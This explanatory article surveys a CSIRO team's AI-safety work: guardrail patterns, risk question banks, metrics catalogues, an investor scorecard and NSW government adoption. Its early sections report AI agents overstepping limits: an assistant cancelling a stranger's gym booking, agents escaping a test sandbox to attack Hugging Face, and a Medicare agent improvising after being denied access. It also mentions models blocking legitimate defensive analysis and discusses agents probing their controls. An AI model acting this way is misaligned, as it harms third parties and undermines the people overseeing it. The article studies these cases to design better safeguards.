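In CSIRO's August 2026 article *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality*, Liming Zhu describes an Australian who asked a personal AI assistant to book gym classes. The gym's software displayed booking restrictions but didn't enforce them, so the assistant booked further ahead than it should have. When the user asked it to move them up a waitlist, it cancelled a stranger's reservation, which the user had not told it to do.

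Zhu doesn't apply the team's patterns to this case. As an illustration, here is what some of them could have done:

- **A guardrail on goals** would probably have let the request through, because wanting to move up a waitlist is harmless. To stop it, the guardrail would have had to foresee the method.
- **Plan validation or cross-reflection** could have rejected the cancellation, but only if the checker knew whose reservation it was. A step described as "free up a place" might have passed.
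- **Human reflection** would have let the user refuse. The user would also have had to know that the place was taken, and stood to gain from approving the plan.
- **A guardrail on tools** could have blocked the cancellation of any reservation that didn't belong to the user. It would have needed to know the owner of the reservation, but nothing about the agent's reasoning.
- **A black box recorder** would not have stopped the cancellation, but the gym could have used its records to restore the booking.

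The guardrail on tools looks best because it depends on one fact that the booking system should have. But somebody still has to think of the rule, and Zhu warns that nobody can predict every route an agent will find. A broader rule that lets the agent change only its own user's records would cover more of those routes. The gym could also enforce this rule on its server, which would protect its customers from agents without guardrails.

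### Can components contain a capable agent?

The main objection to this approach is that components around a model may fail to contain a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal. The Swiss cheese calculation treats failures as accidents, but an agent can look for weaknesses. Suppose each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of getting past every layer. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. How the system responds to blocked attempts matters as much as blocking them. If it shuts the agent down after five blocked attempts, the risk stays at about 0.5%.

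In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the controlled environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had inferred that the company might hold the solutions to their test problems. Zhu writes that the agents gained access and resources to solve the problems, and that power was not their goal. So an agent can look for weaknesses in its controls even when its final goal is harmless.

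In the same article, also online as CSIRO's *AI Alignment*, Zhu considers a proposal for a powerful supervisory AI that checks what other agents plan to do. He replies that alignment "cannot depend on one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy", because the supervisor can be wrong too. He wants to combine AI supervisors with software rules, security controls, monitoring, reversible actions, and human approval for critical steps.

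This is a good answer to the worry that any single guard may fail. It is most convincing for controls that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as refusing the agent a password. It is less convincing for AI supervisors, which may miss the same problems as the agent, and for human approval, which depends on what the agent shows people. Stricter guardrails can also block legitimate work. Zhu writes that when Hugging Face tried to use frontier AI models to analyse the attack, the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers.

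## How does her team assess AI risk, and what have governments adopted?

Guardrails cover only the risks somebody has thought of. A risk assessment is an organised way to look for risks, usually by questioning the people who build or run an AI system. Lu's team first compared other organisations' assessments, then wrote its own.

### What 16 frameworks left out

In *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared 16 frameworks collected in November 2022. Nine came from governments, six from non-profit bodies and one from Microsoft. For each framework, the team recorded the ethics principles it covered, who carried out the assessment, whose work they assessed, and the development stages, regions and sectors it applied to. They also looked at each framework's inputs, assessment process and outputs.

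All eleven frameworks that stated their principles included wellbeing and human-centred values, but only five included contestability. All thirteen that set out a procedure relied on some kind of questionnaire, so the result depended heavily on the judgement of whoever filled it in. Only five clearly specified how to reduce the risks identified. Just two covered risks that remain after a fix or that the fix itself creates, and only briefly.

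Most frameworks also listed their questions without showing how they depended on one another. The EU's online checklist was the exception, because a user's earlier answers could change the later questions.

The team wanted risk assessments to be concrete and connected, the two qualities in the study's title. A concrete assessment is specific enough for its reader to act on. A manager may be satisfied that a project team "checks for bias", but a developer needs to know which test to run. A connected assessment links the manager's answer to the developer's test. Xia and colleagues complain that some frameworks only look concrete, such as those that list several sources of bias but offer no remedy for any of them.

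The team found that most frameworks omit contestability. Because it compared documents and did not observe anyone using them, it could not determine whether assessors who use those frameworks miss more harm.

### One question at three levels

The team built a question bank for assessing AI risk. Sung Une Lee led the work, and Lu was the fifth of eight authors. They took 382 questions from five of the frameworks (those of the US standards agency NIST, the EU, Canada, Microsoft and the state of New South Wales) and merged them into 293. *QB4AIRA* (2023) presented the first version. After trials, the team revised it and added 10 questions based on the EU's AI Act and 22 based on the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. The version in *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) has 245 questions in 26 categories.

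Each of Australia's eight principles has one overall question, with more detailed questions below it at three levels. For transparency and explainability, they include:

1. An executive says whether all users can understand the system's results.
2. A manager says whether the team designed the system to be interpretable from the start.
3. A developer says whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model it could use.

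If the developer answers no, the executive has a reason to doubt the first answer. Xia and colleagues found this connection missing elsewhere. It is a loose connection, since a simple model can still produce results that confuse users, and Lee and colleagues call the lower-level answers only a "crude metric" for the higher-level ones. Each question also belongs to a development stage, so a team that has just started isn't asked about test results.

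The bank fills some gaps better than others. It has 57 questions on accountability but only four on contestability, because only two of its sources, the Canadian and New South Wales frameworks, included any. Its questions also identify problems without necessarily solving them, and for solutions Xia and colleagues had pointed to reusable practices such as the team's own patterns.

Most of the questions need only a yes or no. Lee and colleagues warn that this can encourage a "checkbox mentality", in which a process exists but is poor, and they want people to support their answers with evidence. However, they have written instructions for judging that evidence only for a smaller set of questions for investors, described below.

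Their scoring method for the EU's AI Act has the same weakness. It turns the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 21 questions and gives one point for each yes. A score of 21 means full compliance, and the user chooses the threshold between partial compliance and non-compliance. All the questions count equally, so a system with no human oversight could score 20, the same as one that is merely missing from a public register. A system can also miss full marks because a question doesn't apply to it, unless the user adjusts the formula. The method is useful for listing things to fix, but it gives little indication of how serious they are.

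### The trial on eight projects

Lee and colleagues tried the question bank on eight AI projects at an Australian national research organisation, in fields such as food, health and energy. In early 2023, an assessor interviewed each team for an hour and a half, using three to five questions per principle, mostly from the bank's top two levels. A second round a few months later went into more detail. The assessors rated each risk by its probability and impact.

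The best result came from a drug discovery project. Until going through the questions, its leader had not considered that agreements with universities might affect who owned the chemical formulas stored in their repositories. Across the eight projects, accountability had the most medium and high risks, mainly because teams had not documented who was responsible for what and could not trace their decisions.

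Contestability was rated relatively low risk, but this is weak reassurance because the projects were at an early stage and probably few had users with a decision to contest.

Participants said that the bank sometimes had more questions than they needed and that some didn't suit their project's stage, so the team added the stages. Lee and colleagues note that the project leaders were researchers who could answer at all three levels, while staff in a company may know only their own part. They conclude that the bank is effective at uncovering risks. The drug discovery case supports this, but they didn't compare the bank with an experienced assessor working without it, or report whether the projects changed afterwards.

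### Measuring accountability

*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a separate catalogue on accountability, based on a review of 40 academic and 24 other sources. It divides accountability into three parts. Responsibility covers who answers to whom, auditability covers what they answer for and provides the evidence, and redressability covers how they put things right.

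The catalogue has three kinds of metric: process metrics for what an organisation does, resource metrics for what it has to work with, and product metrics for what it produces.

| Part | Process metrics | Resources | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Clear roles, a governance committee, a stated risk tolerance, training, checks of competence | Laws, standards, guidelines | Job descriptions, policies, training certificates |
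| Auditability | Records of the data, model and system, and audits | Audit guidelines, documentation tools | Version histories, logs, audit reports |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response, built-in redundancy | Incident management tools, case studies | Incident records, backup components |

The catalogue needs more than one metric for the same thing, such as training. A company can train its staff (process), base the course on published standards (resource) and issue certificates (product), but the staff may still not know what to do. The catalogue therefore also includes a competence check, with exams and practical exercises.

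Most entries in the catalogue are metrics only in a loose sense, because they mainly record whether something exists. Redress is the least developed part. Xia and colleagues define it as repair or compensation after harm, but backup components only help keep the system running, so any remedy for someone already harmed has to come from the incident response.

### A scorecard for investors

The team's largest application was for investors who already judge companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) grounds. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) developed it with Alphinity Investment Management and described it in *Integrating ESG and AI*, on which Lu was again the fifth author.

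The researchers interviewed 28 Australian and global companies in eight sectors. Of the companies they invited, 34% declined, some because they were not far along with AI and others because the subject was commercially sensitive. The companies that took part are therefore probably more advanced than average. Even so, only 40% had an internal responsible AI policy, and only 10% had published one. The participants named privacy and cybersecurity as the main issues, and none raised human rights or modern slavery.

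The resulting framework has three steps. In the first, investors look at how an industry uses AI. They rate the legal risk of each use, count how many of nine environmental and social topics it affects, and judge whether the effects could spread to the whole economy. The count includes benefits as well as harms, so a use with a high impact score has wide effects but is not necessarily dangerous.

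In the second step, a company can earn up to ten points for governance measures, such as having a public policy or a director with strong technology experience. A score of eight or more is high, and three or less is low.

The third step consists of 42 questions adapted from the question bank. Investors score each answer from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (comprehensive disclosure) and average the scores for each principle. An average of at least 4.5 is "strong", at least 3 is "moderate", at least 1.5 is "weak", and anything lower is "unacceptable". Investors can overrule the result.

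This scale improves on yes-or-no answers because a company gets no points for an answer it can't support. But it measures disclosure, so a careful company that discloses nothing scores 0, while one that describes a mediocre process in great detail may score well. Averages also hide gaps. A company that scores 5 on three questions about a principle and 0 on a fourth averages 3.75, which is "moderate" even if the fourth question was about reporting serious incidents.

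In the week after the release in April 2024, more than 1,000 people downloaded the report and about 100 downloaded the toolkit. Lee and colleagues planned to survey them. The downloads show interest, but they don't show that any investor made a different decision.

### Privacy and copyright at every stage

Another study shows why a single yes can mislead. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Copyright Protection in Generative AI*, followed training data from the first definition of a task to the reuse of a model's output. Dawen Zhang was the lead author and Lu the eighth of nine. They used EU privacy law and US copyright law as their reference points and found seven challenges:

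- getting consent or a licence in the first place
- letting people find out whether a developer has used their data
- letting them correct it or withdraw consent
- tracing an output to its sources and crediting them
- handling the side effects of removing data
- monitoring for breaches after release
- controlling what happens when outputs become training data for other models

If an artist asks an AI company to delete a picture, the company can remove the file from its dataset. But a model already trained on the picture may still be able to reproduce something close to it, and removing the picture's influence may mean retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "machine unlearning", which tries to avoid retraining, had not proved effective for large models. The company could filter the outputs instead, but users had already found simple ways around such filters. Removing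 many pictures could also make the model less accurate or less fair.

A company could delete a person's data from its files on request but not from its model. Zhang and colleagues argue for protections that cover every stage, such as tags that carry a person's consent along with the data. They acknowledge that the existing version of this idea works only when people post their own material. They call for more research and don't test a solution.

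### New South Wales

The strongest claim of government adoption comes from CSIRO, which says that New South Wales (NSW) adopted a modified version of the question bank in its AI assurance framework. The state's original framework had been one of the question bank's five sources.

Government documents confirm that Lu's organisation contributed to the state's framework, now called the AI Assessment Framework, but they don't mention the question bank. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* says the state delivered the redesign in partnership with Data61. CSIRO's *Building Trust in Government AI* credits the state for leading the work and for the basic model. Data61 refined the logic of the questions, adjusted the scoring and tested the result.

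The old assessment took more than 40 hours and asked agencies to rate their own risk, according to NSW Government's *AI for public servants*. The state says the new one takes less than 30 minutes. An agency answers 16 questions, and the tool works out the level of risk and the safeguards the agency must apply. Optional questions cover more specific risks. Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework* says every state agency must use the tool for any AI system, repeat the assessment when the system changes, and send high-risk and critical cases to an independent review committee. For example, a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services counts as high risk because it may collect sensitive information and influence the advice they get.

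The tool separates two kinds of risk. Intrinsic risks come with the task, whoever or whatever performs it, such as a medical decision that can't be reversed. Design risks come from choices such as how much autonomy the system has or whether people can get a wrong result corrected. Better design reduces only design risks, so officials also have to ask whether to use AI for the task at all.

Several layers of rules flag dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no means of redress. A separate score then adds up the risks, and a mismatch between the rules and the score can reveal an unusual case. This addresses the problem of unconnected questions more thoroughly than the bank's three levels do. CSIRO also says that the designers avoided asking whether an agency has used a particular safeguard, as many of the bank's questions do. NSW changed the approach considerably, whatever it took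 from the bank.

### Has adoption changed anything?

CSIRO says Data61 tested the new logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty were reference cases with known risk levels, drawn from real NSW projects, the EU's AI Act and records of past incidents. The tool consistently picked out the high-risk cases, though CSIRO doesn't give an error rate. This is good evidence that the tool sorts descriptions of AI systems sensibly, but it doesn't show that the systems became safer.

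CSIRO's and the state's accounts of the redesign give no example of a system that an agency changed or abandoned because of an assessment. The main practical benefit they report is the time saved. The effect on older systems may also be small, since agencies reportedly don't have to reassess existing systems that haven't changed greatly (iTnews, *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*).

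There is still a reasonable case for questionnaires. They are cheap, they leave a record of who said what, and they can make people think of something they had missed, as in the drug discovery project. The NSW version also prevents an agency from deciding for itself that a high-risk system needs no review.

Questionnaires are limited by what people know and are willing to say. NSW no longer lets agencies choose their own risk rating, but agencies still supply the answers that determine it. An official who doesn't realise that a chatbot will receive medical details may answer every question honestly and still get the wrong rating. A form is also a poor way to learn how an AI agent will behave, since even its developers may not know. Questionnaires seem better suited to deciding which systems need proper testing and outside review than to replacing either.

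### Federal tools and the proposed mandates

CSIRO also says that the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of AI in government* (2024) adopted the pattern catalogue, but doesn't explain what form this took. Under the framework, the federal, state and territory governments are expected to develop their own approaches to assurance. The Australian Government refers to the catalogue more clearly in its guidance for a pilot of a federal AI assessment, which lists it among the resources that officials "may also wish to consult".

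CSIRO says Lu has contributed to Australia's AI safety standards, but doesn't describe her role. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard came out in 2024, and organisations could choose whether to follow it, as with the ethics principles.

In November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed mandatory AI safety rules. Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents at Monash University, calls them "a genuinely good first step" in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) and considers the parts on reporting and evaluation solid. He points to a recent breach involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the government took about three months to learn about. His colleague Geoff Webb wants the law to make clear that those who create and deploy AI systems are responsible for what the systems do.

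If the rules become law, companies will have a stronger reason to use tools like the metrics catalogue, which already covers logs, audits and incident reports. The team could also map its question bank to the new rules, as it did for the EU's AI Act. A company's answers would then be part of its legal compliance, which would give it more reason to answer carefully but also to present itself favourably.

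Arora's main criticism applies to the question bank as well. He says an agent in the Medicare case had a vague goal and no firm instruction to stop, so it improvised when it was denied access. He wants companies to write down what each agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do, and to make it stop and report when it is refused access. One of the bank's questions for agents is whether the design provides an "appropriate level of oversight and control". A company could answer yes without having written down any of the limits Arora wants.

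### The United Nations panel

Lu's most prominent role in AI governance is her seat on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where she is the only Australian among 40 members. They began serving in 2026. CSIRO describes the panel as the first global scientific body devoted entirely to AI. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Most members are academics, but some work for companies, including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta.

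Lu leads the panel's Working Group 4, which covers security, systems and environmental implications. Her team's tools have touched on all three. Under the investor framework, for example, developers of high-risk AI and foundation models are asked to report their energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and waste.
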